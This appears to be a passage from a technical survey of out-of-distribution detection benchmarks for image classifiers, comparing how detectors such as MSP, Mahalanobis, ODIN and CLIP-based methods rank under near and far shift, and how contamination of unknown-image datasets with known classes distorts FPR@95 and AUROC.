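The clear exceptions are GradNorm, which bases its score on the network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the network's features. Their AUROCs rise by only about nine and six points, respectively, over the whole range. Long and colleagues suspect that these detectors respond to low-level image properties that CLIP doesn't capture. That seems plausible, but it can't fully explain GradNorm's small rise, because on the generated images GradNorm responds to semantic shift about as strongly as the other detectors do.

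### Does this contradict ImageNet-OOD?

On the photographs, semantic shift clearly has the larger effect for most detectors. This seems to conflict with the ImageNet-OOD study, where detectors rejected drawings and toys of known classes more readily than photographs of unknown classes.

One possible explanation is that the two studies covered different ranges of shift. The semantic levels in IS-OOD range from subspecies of known animals to objects such as gaskets. Its covariate levels vary less, since ImageNet-21K consists mostly of web photographs like those in ImageNet-1K. In the ImageNet-OOD study, covariate shift varies more. The unknown classes are mostly siblings of known ones, while ImageNet-R adds tattoos, paintings and toys. The kind of shift that varies more in a test will tend to affect the scores more.

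Long and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures of ImageNet-21K classes in 51 styles, including papercut, stained glass and pixel art. With these stronger changes, more covariate shift made unknown images easier to detect for five of the eight detectors, whereas it had made unknown photographs harder to detect. For Mahalanobis, covariate shift even had a slightly larger effect than semantic shift. We would expect this if detectors treat a strange enough style as a sign of an unknown image, and it fits the results on ImageNet-R.

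But range doesn't explain everything. MSP hardly responded to the style of the generated images, and DICE, GradNorm and RankFeat changed slightly in the opposite direction. The levels for the generated images are also on a different scale, because they depend on the text prompts, and a network can recognise generated images by their peculiar patterns.

The results also differ partly because the studies changed different images. In IS-OOD, the known images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs, and only the unknowns vary. IS-OOD can show that a gasket is easier to reject than an unfamiliar subspecies of elephant, but it doesn't test whether a detector wrongly rejects a drawing of a known elephant, as ImageNet-OOD does. A detector can do well on distant classes and still reject too many drawings, so both sets of results can be right. Determining how much each kind of shift contributes would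 require applying the same style changes to known and unknown images and measuring the effects on one scale.

### When the distance comes from a model

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" because they assume it has learned from enough data to grade all the images fairly. This works best when the detectors being tested are unrelated to CLIP. A detector that measures how far an image is from its nearest known neighbours in CLIP's features scores images in almost the same way as IS-OOD grades them, so it would easily reject the distant images, more or less by definition. Its AUROC would rise steeply with the level even if CLIP's distances were wrong. Detectors built on similar vision-language models could benefit to a lesser degree.

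KNN, which also measures distance to neighbours, had the steepest rise of the eight detectors. It used ResNet-50 features rather than CLIP's, so only the method is similar. KNN may simply be good at detecting distant classes.

The bias can also work against a detector. ImageNet-O contains images that fooled ResNet-50 with MSP, so that combination was bound to do badly on it. C-OOD treats models alike by giving each one its own worst classes, but then the models aren't tested on a common set of images. A CLP ensemble can make the same mistakes as the classifier under test if they have similar architectures and training data. WordNet doesn't depend on any detector, so there is good reason to keep using it despite its uneven links. If a detector's results follow the same pattern on a WordNet grading and a CLIP grading, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of either measure.

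A network may be unable to pass a given test because of how its training classes were defined. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that training makes a classifier sensitive to the differences between its own classes and insensitive to everything else. ImageNet-1K has more than 100 dog breeds, so a classifier has to learn what distinguishes them, and a new breed is a fair test. CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, so training on it doesn't require a classifier to tell breeds apart. In one experiment, they trained one network on 100 separate breeds and another with those breeds merged into a single class. MSP detected unfamiliar breeds with an AUROC of 74.0% on the first network and 51.4% on the second.

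A proposed way to check existing benchmarks is a separability probe. The network's features are frozen, and a simple linear classifier is trained on them to tell known images from unknown ones, using half of the unknown images and an equal number of known images. The probe's AUROC is the separability of the test, and computing it takes about ten minutes on one GPU. A very high value means the test may be too easy to be useful. A value near 50% means the features hold little information a linear rule could use, so a detector may fail because of the features rather than its own method.

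The probe learns from labelled examples of the unknown classes in the test, which no detector has in real use. High separability therefore doesn't always make a test trivial. If the probe reaches 95% and MSP reaches 60%, the network's features contain information that MSP fails to use, so the test is useful for developing better detectors. The test is trivial only if ordinary detectors also get close to 100%. The probe can also rely on covariate shift, so high separability doesn't show that the classes differ in meaning. If separability is low, the tester should check whether the unknown classes differ from the known ones in any way useful for the network's training task before blaming the detector.

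## Do detectors rank differently on close and distant classes?

Besides their test on all of ImageNet-1K, Linderman and colleagues ran a smaller one with 100 ImageNet classes. They removed 17 classes before training, 2 of them fine (single classes at the bottom of the tree) and 15 coarse (whole branches near the root). These are the AUROCs, averaged over three training runs:

| Detector | Fine | Coarse | Published overall |
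| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.3% |
| ODIN | 72.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.1% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| MOS | 70.0% | 96.7% | 93.7% |

The overall column puts MOS first and Mahalanobis last. On the fine classes alone, Mahalanobis is first and MOS last.

The overall score depends on the mix of unknowns. Each pair behind an AUROC contains one unknown image, which is either fine or coarse, so the pooled AUROC is an average weighted by the share of each. If *f* is the share of fine images, then

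overall = *f* × fine + (1 − *f*) × coarse

Every ImageNet class has the same number of test images, so *f* is 2/17, or about 12%. For Mahalanobis, that gives (2 × 78.05 + 15 × 91.34) / 17 = 89.78%, which matches the published figure. The formula also matches the published figures for MSP and ODIN, and is within 0.2 points for MOS.

With equal numbers of fine and coarse images, the results would be:

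- Mahalanobis: (78.05 + 91.34) / 2 = 84.7%
- ODIN: (72.93 + 95.90) / 2 = 84.4%
- MOS: (70.00 + 96.66) / 2 = 83.3%
- MSP: (72.47 + 92.62) / 2 = 82.5%

With the same networks and detectors, Mahalanobis moves from last to first as the share of fine-grained unknowns grows. MOS leads when fewer than about 21% of the unknowns are fine-grained, ODIN leads between 21% and 47%, and Mahalanobis leads above 47%.

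Mahalanobis's lead of 0.3 points over ODIN in the equal mix is too small to take seriously, because ODIN's fine score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. The contrast between Mahalanobis and MOS is much clearer. Mahalanobis is 8 points better on the fine classes and 5 points worse on the coarse ones, and none of those four scores had a standard deviation above 0.8. But all three runs used the same two fine classes, and a different pair might have given a different order. The table is therefore only weak evidence that Mahalanobis is good at close classes in general, though it is good evidence that the mix affects the ranking.

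In one example from the same paper, even the network stays fixed and only the score changes. Linderman and colleagues' hierarchical classifier chooses a branch at each node of a tree until it reaches a class. An image can be scored by the probability of the whole path or by the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at the node where it is lowest. When the classifier is trained to be uncertain at nodes off the correct path, the path probability is better on fine classes (79.4% against 76.8%) and the entropy score is better on coarse ones (98.2% against 95.1%).

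Detectors can also rank differently on coarse classes and unrelated datasets. MOS beat ODIN by 0.8 points on the coarse classes but trailed it by 1.4 to 2.1 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) looked for a consistent ranking of detectors across the usual small datasets. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and took the unknowns from seven datasets, including celebrity faces and STL-10, which has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. After excluding pairs with too much overlap, they had 16 combinations of known and unknown data.

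The paper that introduced pairwise OOD detection (POD) compared it with MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis. POD averages the squared distances from an image to 20 training images of each class, and uses the average for the closest class. Every detector's settings had to be chosen without using unknown images.

No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest to winning, with 14 wins over MSP and 12 each over ODIN and POD. The following AUROCs, averaged over three runs, include both of its losses to MSP:

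| Known | Unknown | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | POD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 82.7% | 84.7% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% | 89.3% |

Closeness alone doesn't determine which detector is better. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Mahalanobis does worse than MSP on the two sets of similar objects and better on scenes and house numbers, which looks like an effect of distance. But the unknowns in the last row are also similar objects, and there Mahalanobis does better than MSP by three points.

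In the win counts, a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 7. With SVHN as the known data, Mahalanobis beat MSP on all six unknown datasets, but never by more than 1.2 points. On faces, Mahalanobis tied with ODIN at 97.0%, and Tajwar and colleagues broke the tie with a second metric. They don't report the spread between runs, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret.

Two artificial datasets show why such reversals can happen. In each, a straight line can separate two known classes of points on a plane. In the first dataset, the unknown points lie far beyond one of the classes, well away from the line. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the line, so MSP is higher for every unknown point than for any known point, and its AUROC is 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second dataset, the unknown points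 lie near the line, where the classifier is unsure, and MSP gets 100%. The known points are mostly spread out in rings, but a few stray ones lie close to the unknown points. Many known points are therefore farther from their nearest neighbour than the unknown points are, and the distance method gets only 32.5%.

The amount of training data also changed the order. When Tajwar and colleagues used only 10% of the training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 3 of the 16 pairs instead of 12. Mahalanobis has to estimate how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of data. Tuning changed the order too. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, Mahalanobis beat ODIN by 88.1% to 81.2% with fixed settings, but ODIN won by 96.2% to 94.3% when both were tuned on SVHN images.

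### Why Mahalanobis can be best or worst on close classes

A larger reversal appears in Techapanurak and Okatani's *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021), which treats irrelevant inputs and new classes as separate problems. For irrelevant inputs, they trained a classifier on 101 kinds of food and tested it on dogs, plant seedlings, birds and cars. For new classes, they removed eight foods that are also ImageNet classes, trained on 46 of the other 93 and used the remaining 47 as unknowns.

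The table gives AUROCs for networks that started from ImageNet weights. The "irrelevant" column averages the four unrelated datasets.

| Detector | Irrelevant images | Held-out foods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| ODIN, set without unknowns | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.0% | 61.9% |

Cosine similarity compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class, and requires a modified last layer. It did well on both tests. Mahalanobis was 24 points behind it on the held-out foods, where standard deviations were 0.5 points or less, but slightly ahead on the other test. When training started from random weights, Mahalanobis was near chance on the held-out foods (51.3%, against 82.5% for MSP).

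MSP's average on the irrelevant images also masks a poor result on one dataset. Its AUROC was above 91% on dogs, birds and cars but only 54.3% on seedlings, the hardest dataset for MSP despite being in the *easy* group.

The food results seem to contradict those of Linderman and colleagues, who found that Mahalanobis was the best of four detectors on fine classes. The likely explanation is that the two studies used different versions of Mahalanobis. Techapanurak and Okatani added up the distances from several layers of the network. Linderman and colleagues used a relative version, which subtracts a measure of how unusual the image is compared with the training data as a whole, so the score depends more on the individual classes. They chose it because it did better than the original.

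In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested the original and relative versions of the Mahalanobis detector on the same ImageNet-1K network. The relative version scored 77.0% against the original's 55.4% on the near-OOD group, and 86.4% against 74.3% on the far-OOD group. A ranking that lists "Mahalanobis" without specifying the version can therefore be misleading.

### ImageNet-X: siblings on both sides

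The detectors discussed so far work on classifiers trained for a fixed set of classes. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) asked whether the ranking also changes for detectors built on CLIP. They thought the common tests had become too easy to show differences between the newer methods, and that the harder tests mixed in covariate shift by taking unknowns from other datasets.

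Their benchmark, ImageNet-X, splits ImageNet-1K itself:

1. Group the 1,000 classes by their immediate parent in the hierarchy, which gives 558 groups.
2. Divide the classes in each group into two halves.
3. Combine the halves so that 500 classes are known and 500 unknown, with 25,000 test images on each side.

For example, this split treats the dalmatian as known and the Great Pyrenees as unknown. CLIP doesn't have to be retrained for it, because the unknown classes can be left off its list of class names. As with other pretrained models, though, its training data probably included pictures of the unknown classes.

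The split also can't give every class a close relative on the other side, because with 1,000 classes in 558 groups, at least 116 groups must contain a single class. ImageNet-X therefore also mixes distances, although it has many close pairs.

Noda and colleagues compared nine detectors. MCM is essentially MSP for CLIP, and GL-MCM also uses parts of the image. NegLabel adds a large list of words unlike the known class names and rejects images that match those words better than the class names. EOE uses a language model to suggest names of possible unknown classes, and CLIPN uses an extra text encoder trained to represent negations such as "not a dog". CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt learn their prompts from 16 images of each known class, and IDPrompt learns from one.

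| Detector | Common test | Hard test | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| LoCoOp | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |
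| IDPrompt | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 62.3% |

The common test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and takes unknowns from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. NegLabel ranks first on this test but eighth of nine on ImageNet-X, where NegPrompt ranks first. This may be because NegLabel's extra words were chosen to be unlike the known class names, so they should match pictures of textures more readily than pictures of an unlisted dog breed.

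We compared the detectors' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the common test and ImageNet-X is about 0.22. This figure is rough because it covers only nine detectors, but it suggests that the common test poorly predicts how detectors rank on ImageNet-X.

Closeness alone can't explain the change in order. The hard test's unknowns, which come from SSB-hard and NINCO, are also close to the known classes, yet its order resembles that of the common test (a correlation of 0.85) more than that of ImageNet-X (0.63). The common and hard tests also have twice as many known classes as ImageNet-X and take their unknowns from outside ImageNet-1K, and either difference could affect the order.

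Noda and colleagues average the few-shot results over three runs but give no measure of spread, and they tried only one split of the classes. EOE and CLIPN are effectively tied on ImageNet-X, at 0.01 points apart. NegPrompt's lead of almost four points and NegLabel's fall from first to eighth are more convincing, though another split could change both somewhat.

### Adding drawings, camera traps and satellites

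ImageNet-FS-X uses the same division of classes but adds images from ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (artificially damaged images). All nine AUROCs fall, by 3.7 to 7.3 points, but their order hardly changes (the rank correlation with ImageNet-X is 0.90).

Covariate shift can still affect rankings. In ImageNet-FS-X, drawings and damaged images appear among both the known and the unknown classes, so a detector can't gain or lose much by rejecting all drawings. The full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD v1.5 add such images only to the known classes, and the order changes. On the near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K, MSP leads MOS by 76.0% to 72.9% in the standard test, but MOS leads by 66.2% to 60.8% in the full-spectrum test.

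Noda and colleagues also suggest that learning from a few images makes a detector depend more on the style of those images, because the few-shot methods lost more on average (5.9 points versus 5.3 for the others). The evidence is weak, since the difference is small and CLIPN, which is not a few-shot method, lost the most.

Their Wilds-FS-X benchmark uses two collections closer to real applications. The wildlife part has camera-trap photographs of 181 species and a class for empty frames. Noda and colleagues chose 91 species at random as known and treated the other species and the empty frames as unknown. The covariate shift comes from cameras at new locations. The satellite part has 62 types of building and land use, half of them known, and its covariate shift comes from images taken in other years.

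On the wildlife images, the order is almost the reverse of that on ImageNet-X, with NegLabel first at 78.7% and NegPrompt last at 57.6%. The random split doesn't control how close the species are, and an empty frame is a very different unknown from an unfamiliar deer. The detectors also rely on CLIP, which without further training correctly identified only 8% of the known animals at the original locations and 15% at the new ones.

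On the satellite images, all nine methods scored between 51% and 56%. These scores are too close to chance for a ranking to be useful, and none of the methods could reliably reject an unknown type of building.

### Where the order holds

OpenOOD v1.5 includes enough detectors to check how closely the near and far rankings agree. Zhang and colleagues found that no detector was best on every dataset. ASH leads the detectors that need no retraining on both the near and far groups for ImageNet-1K, but is well below MSP on both for CIFAR-10. Within ImageNet-1K, they found that near and far scores were roughly proportional, so a detector that improved on one group was likely to improve on the other.

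| Detector | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 78.7% | 91.3% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 81.9% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH and ReAct rank first and second on both the near and far ImageNet-1K groups, and the same four detectors fill the last four places on both. The ranks in between are much less stable. Of the 19 detectors tested without retraining, ViM is third on the far group and 14th on the near group, while MSP is 15th on the far group and 7th on the near one. The rank correlation between the two groups is about 0.42 over all 19 detectors and slightly negative without the bottom four. A detector's rank on one group therefore helps to identify very poor detectors on the other, but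 not to choose among the reasonable ones.

Zhang and colleagues used a single pretrained ImageNet-1K network, so these figures have no standard deviations. They trained three networks on ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes. On this subset, MSP beats KNN by 1.8 points on the near group and loses by 3.0 on the far group. This reversal is clearly larger than the variation between runs, as no standard deviation exceeds 0.22 points.

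A method can also lead on a near group for reasons other than closeness. Outlier exposure had the best near score on CIFAR-100 (88.3%), but on the far group (81.4%) it was behind several methods that used no outliers. Its training outliers came from ImageNet classes, and one of the two near datasets is TinyImageNet. The tests on birds and aircraft in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* showed the opposite pattern, with large gains on coarse unknowns and none on fine ones. Which group benefits seems to depend on what the training outliers resemble.

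Training methods can keep the same order at both distances. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained networks with four objectives, five times each:

- Cross-entropy, the usual objective, rewards a high probability for the correct class.
- Average precision (AP) loss rewards ranking members of a class above other images.
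- Prototype loss pulls images towards a learned centre for their class.
- Triplet loss pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away.

| Objective | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 83.5% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| AP loss | 82.5% | 90.5% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Prototype loss | 80.8% | 89.7% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
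| Triplet loss | 74.4% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

On ImageNet-200, the detectors rank in the same order for near and far unknowns, and the gaps between them are larger than the variation between runs. Triplet loss is last by a wide margin, perhaps because its network is a much worse classifier. Its accuracy is 68%, compared with 86% to 87% for the others.

On CIFAR-100, triplet loss ranks last on the near group and first on the far group. Its four-point deficit on the near group is real. On the far group that deficit disappears, but triplet loss isn't really better there, because it leads cross-entropy by only 0.04 points, with standard deviations of about one point. On CIFAR-10, the leads at both distances are within the variation between runs.

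Genç and colleagues paired each objective with a score that suits it, such as the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss. Their results therefore compare combinations of training and scoring, all on one type of network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* notes that researchers often validate a detector on a single training recipe. Its analysis of 56 ImageNet networks found large differences between recipes, so a ranking of detectors from one network may not hold on another.

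### One score for each distance

According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), people usually choose a detector by tuning on held-out unknowns or by taking the best average over benchmarks. Every such average depends on its mix of unknowns, which is often accidental. OpenOOD v1.5 averages the scores on SSB-hard and NINCO, so each counts for half of the near-OOD result. Noda and colleagues instead pooled the images from the two datasets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so SSB-hard would make up about 89% of their hard test.

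It is better to report a separate score for each band of distance, along with the number of classes in the band and the spread over training runs and, if possible, over different choices of classes. Readers can then weight the scores by the mix of unknowns they expect. If 80% of the unknowns are like Linderman's fine classes, Mahalanobis would score 80.7% and MOS 75.3%. If only 5% are, Mahalanobis would score 90.7% and MOS 95.3%.

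The same calculation works for FPR@95 when the threshold comes from the known images, because it then doesn't depend on the mix of unknowns. The calculation doesn't work for the reversed version, where the threshold comes from the unknowns, or for AUPR.

The mix of close and distant unknown classes does not always affect which detector scores higher. On the full ImageNet-1K test, ODIN beat MSP by 2.0 points on fine unknowns, 0.5 on medium ones and 1.5 on coarse ones, so ODIN leads under any weighting of the three groups.

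## Are the supposedly unknown images really unknown?

The OOD images in a benchmark are supposed to show nothing the classifier has learned. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by looking at the images in the datasets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K. In the Places set from Huang and Li's suite, 59.5% of the images contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. If a detector accepts such an image, it may have responded to the known object, but the result is still scored as an error.

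### How known objects get in

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the unknown class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In incidental contamination, the class is new but a photograph also contains a known object, such as an airliner in a picture labelled "sky" or a plate next to a table knife.

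Near-OOD tests are especially prone to categorical contamination because their designers choose unknown classes that are related to known ones, and two related labels can easily cover the same thing. Long and colleagues give the example of "corn" and "food". Yang and colleagues found that many pictures in the "basin" class of Galil and colleagues' C-OOD benchmark look just like those in the known class "lakeside". They also point out that nearly every ImageNet picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class.

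Removing every class above or below the known classes in WordNet doesn't catch all of these pairs. For example, "aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in the hierarchy, and "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, although most of its pictures show German shepherds.

Incidental contamination doesn't depend on how close the unknown class is to the known ones. Many photographs show several things while the label names only one, and ImageNet-1K's classes include many everyday objects. In another of Long and colleagues' examples, an image labelled "athlete" also shows a T-shirt, which is a known class.

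### Four hundred images from each dataset

Bitterwolf and colleagues audited 400 random images from each dataset. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any known class, even in the background, and they left unclear images out of the calculation.

| Dataset | What the unknowns are | Images with a known object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things | 57.0% |
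| SSB-easy | Distant ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Close ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, each share has a margin of error of up to about five points, which is small compared with the differences between datasets. Species contains 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species, which its makers chose because they are not in ImageNet-21K. But the largest of its ten groups is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a general "mushroom" class.

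Choosing distant unknowns gave little protection against contamination. Places and Textures are both common far-OOD sets, and SSB-easy is more contaminated than SSB-hard, even though Vaze and colleagues picked its classes to be far from the known ones. Filtering by class wasn't enough either. After Galil and colleagues' filtering, C-OOD still had an "orange tree" class, although "orange" is a known class.

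Most of the contamination in Textures is incidental, coming from patterns whose names don't match an ImageNet-1K class. The version of Textures from the OpenImage-O paper leaves out four patterns that do match, such as "honeycombed" (honeycomb) and "cobwebbed" (spider web), but 20.0% of its images still show a known object. For example, the "striped" pattern includes pictures of zebras.

The two cleanest datasets are also far-OOD sets, so distance is a poor guide to whether a dataset is clean or contaminated. Human labellers had decided which images in OpenImage-O were OOD, which probably explains its low share of known-class images.

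In 2025, *ClusterMine* cited the figure for Places and noted that the suite containing that dataset was still widely used. The audit didn't cover SUN, the suite's other scene dataset.

### Checking NINCO by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that automatic filtering can't produce a test that is both clean and challenging, because the filter would have to solve the problem that the test poses. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand.

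They first chose 64 classes that don't fall under any known class, 35 from Species and the rest from other collections or new web searches. An ImageNet class often has several names, and a candidate had to fall outside all of them. For example, the known orangutan class is named both *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species, and "orangutan", so Sumatran orangutans can't count as unknown. The northern elephant seal does count as unknown, because it has no external ears and so isn't a sea lion.

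They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. As a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, they displayed a Vision Transformer's five most likely classes for each image. They removed an image in any of these cases:

- a known object was at least partly visible
- they couldn't tell whether it contained a known object
- the unknown object itself was missing, as in pictures of animal traces

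This left 5,879 images. The displayed predictions could have introduced a small bias, since people are more likely to spot an object that a network has already predicted. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes to be challenging and diverse rather than at random, so an average over NINCO doesn't estimate the error rate for any particular application.

### How cleaning changes the comparison

Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their audit samples in the same way and compared detectors on the original and cleaned versions. The table gives the FPR@95 of MSP and Mahalanobis on a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

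| Dataset | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

(It is a coincidence that MSP's 59.5% on Places equals the share of images with known objects.)

After cleaning, Mahalanobis's lead over MSP grows from 1.2 to 7.9 points on Places and from 16.7 to 24.4 points on Species. The Places result is less certain because only about 150 images were left, so the 7.9-point lead is a difference of about 12 images, compared with about 42 on Species.

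Contamination narrows the gap partly because both detectors accept most of the images with known objects. These images add errors to both scores and leave fewer images on which the detectors can differ. Contamination can also penalise a better network for recognising a known object. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a flying fox, a true unknown, has oranges in the background. The Vision Transformer recognises the oranges and gives "orange" a high probability, so MSP accepts the image, which counts as an error. A ResNet-50's top prediction is "squirrel monkey", but with a low probability, so MSP rejects the image, which counts as a success.

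Cleaning also makes distance appear to matter more. For MSP on a pretrained ConvNeXt, the FPR@95 on the cleaned samples is 30.5% for SSB-easy and 51.0% for SSB-hard. The paper lists 71.5% and 77.1% for the original samples, but these figures appear to cover only the images that cleaning removed, because the percentages in those columns fit samples of 249 and 192 images, not 400. Combining the removed and remaining images gives 56.0% for SSB-easy and 63.5% for SSB-hard. Removing the images with known objects would then widen the gap between easy and hard classes from 7.5 points to 20.5.

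### The expected effect on FPR@95 and AUROC

A simple model gives a rough size for the effect. Let *p* be the share of the OOD set that contains known objects, and suppose that these images score exactly like ordinary ID images. A perfect detector rejects all the true unknowns. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of ID images, and so also 95% of the images with known objects. Its false-positive rate is therefore

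FPR@95 = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 0.95 = 0.95*p*

For AUROC, take a random ID image and a random image from the OOD set. With probability 1 − *p*, the second image is a true unknown and the detector ranks the pair correctly. With probability *p*, it scores like any other ID image, and the detector ranks the pair correctly half the time. This gives

AUROC = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.5 = 1 − *p*/2

For Places, *p* is 0.595, so even a perfect detector should have an FPR@95 of 56.5% and an AUROC of about 70%.

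Real detectors do much better than this. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, and reports the best result for each dataset. The table compares these results with the limits from the formulas.

| Dataset | FPR@95, limit | FPR@95, measured | AUROC, limit | AUROC, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 70.3% | 94.6% |
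| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| C-OOD | 36.3% | 13.8% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.4% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The measured results exceed the limits on all five datasets. Even the 78.7% AUROC that Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021 for Max-Logit on SSB-easy is above the limit of 73.3%.

The assumption about scores must therefore be wrong. A known object that is in the background or partly hidden often doesn't score like the main subject of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The Vision Transformer's results on Places support this, since the original and cleaned figures imply that MSP and Mahalanobis accepted only 70% to 75% of the images that cleaning removed, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images. EVA02-L's best detector must have accepted fewer than half of the Places images with known objects, even if it accepted no true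 unknowns.

The formulas are easy to correct for this. If a detector accepts a share *a* of the images with known objects and a share *F* of the true unknowns, then

FPR@95 = (1 − *p*)*F* + *pa*

A low FPR@95 on Places can therefore come from rejecting unfamiliar scenes (a low *F*) or from rejecting pictures of hay (a low *a*). Under the strict definition, only the first is good detection. The published figure of 25.3% doesn't separate the two, so it is not clearly better than the 56.5% that the imaginary perfect detector would get.

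The EVA02-L results are also somewhat optimistic for two other reasons. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector separately for each dataset and metric. They also removed 1,635 images from the ID data that showed no known class or were too ambiguous to label. Such images probably tend to get low scores, so removing them would raise the threshold and lower the FPR@95.

Cleaning the datasets largely removes the ambiguity. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the 2,715 images that remained from eleven of the audited datasets. The best detector had an FPR@95 of 12.2% on this combined set, which is much better evidence of how often it accepts true unknowns.

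### A trained class among the unknowns

If every image in the OOD set belongs to a known class, *p* is 1 and the simple model predicts an AUROC of 50%. The actual AUROC can be lower if the detector scores those images as more typical than the rest of the ID data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in document classification, where a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%.

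The detector switches off small parts of the network, called attention heads, and measures how the network's internal features respond. It learns the usual responses from the training documents and rejects documents whose responses are unusual. The supposedly unknown class was "Memo", which is similar to the other classes. But the network had been trained to recognise memos, and the data used to fit the detector included those training examples, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar.

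Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never learned, raised the AUROC to 93.6% without retraining. Training the network again without memos raised the AUROC on memos from 32.6% to 91.1%. This retraining also improved two standard detectors, raising Mahalanobis from 55.5% to 93.7% and a nearest-neighbour detector from 63.4% to 92.4%.

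The contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in Places is in the test images, and removing some of them can fix it. Here, every memo was a valid example of its class, but that class was still in the training data.

This leak can be recognised because a classifier trained on labelled examples separates the class easily, even though unsupervised detectors miss it. Balachandran also trained a simple linear classifier on labelled memos and other documents, and it separated the two perfectly, which is plausible for a class the network has learned to distinguish. When a new class is simply hard, the labelled classifier makes errors too. On a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, it scored 88.2%, while the detectors scored only 51% to 60%.

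The proposed rule is to suspect a leak when the labelled classifier is nearly perfect and no ordinary detector reaches 65%. In a controlled test on image classifiers, the rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. This adds a caution to the separability probe from Long and colleagues' follow-up paper. When the probe does very well and every detector fails, the test may be a useful challenge, but it may also contain a class from the training data.

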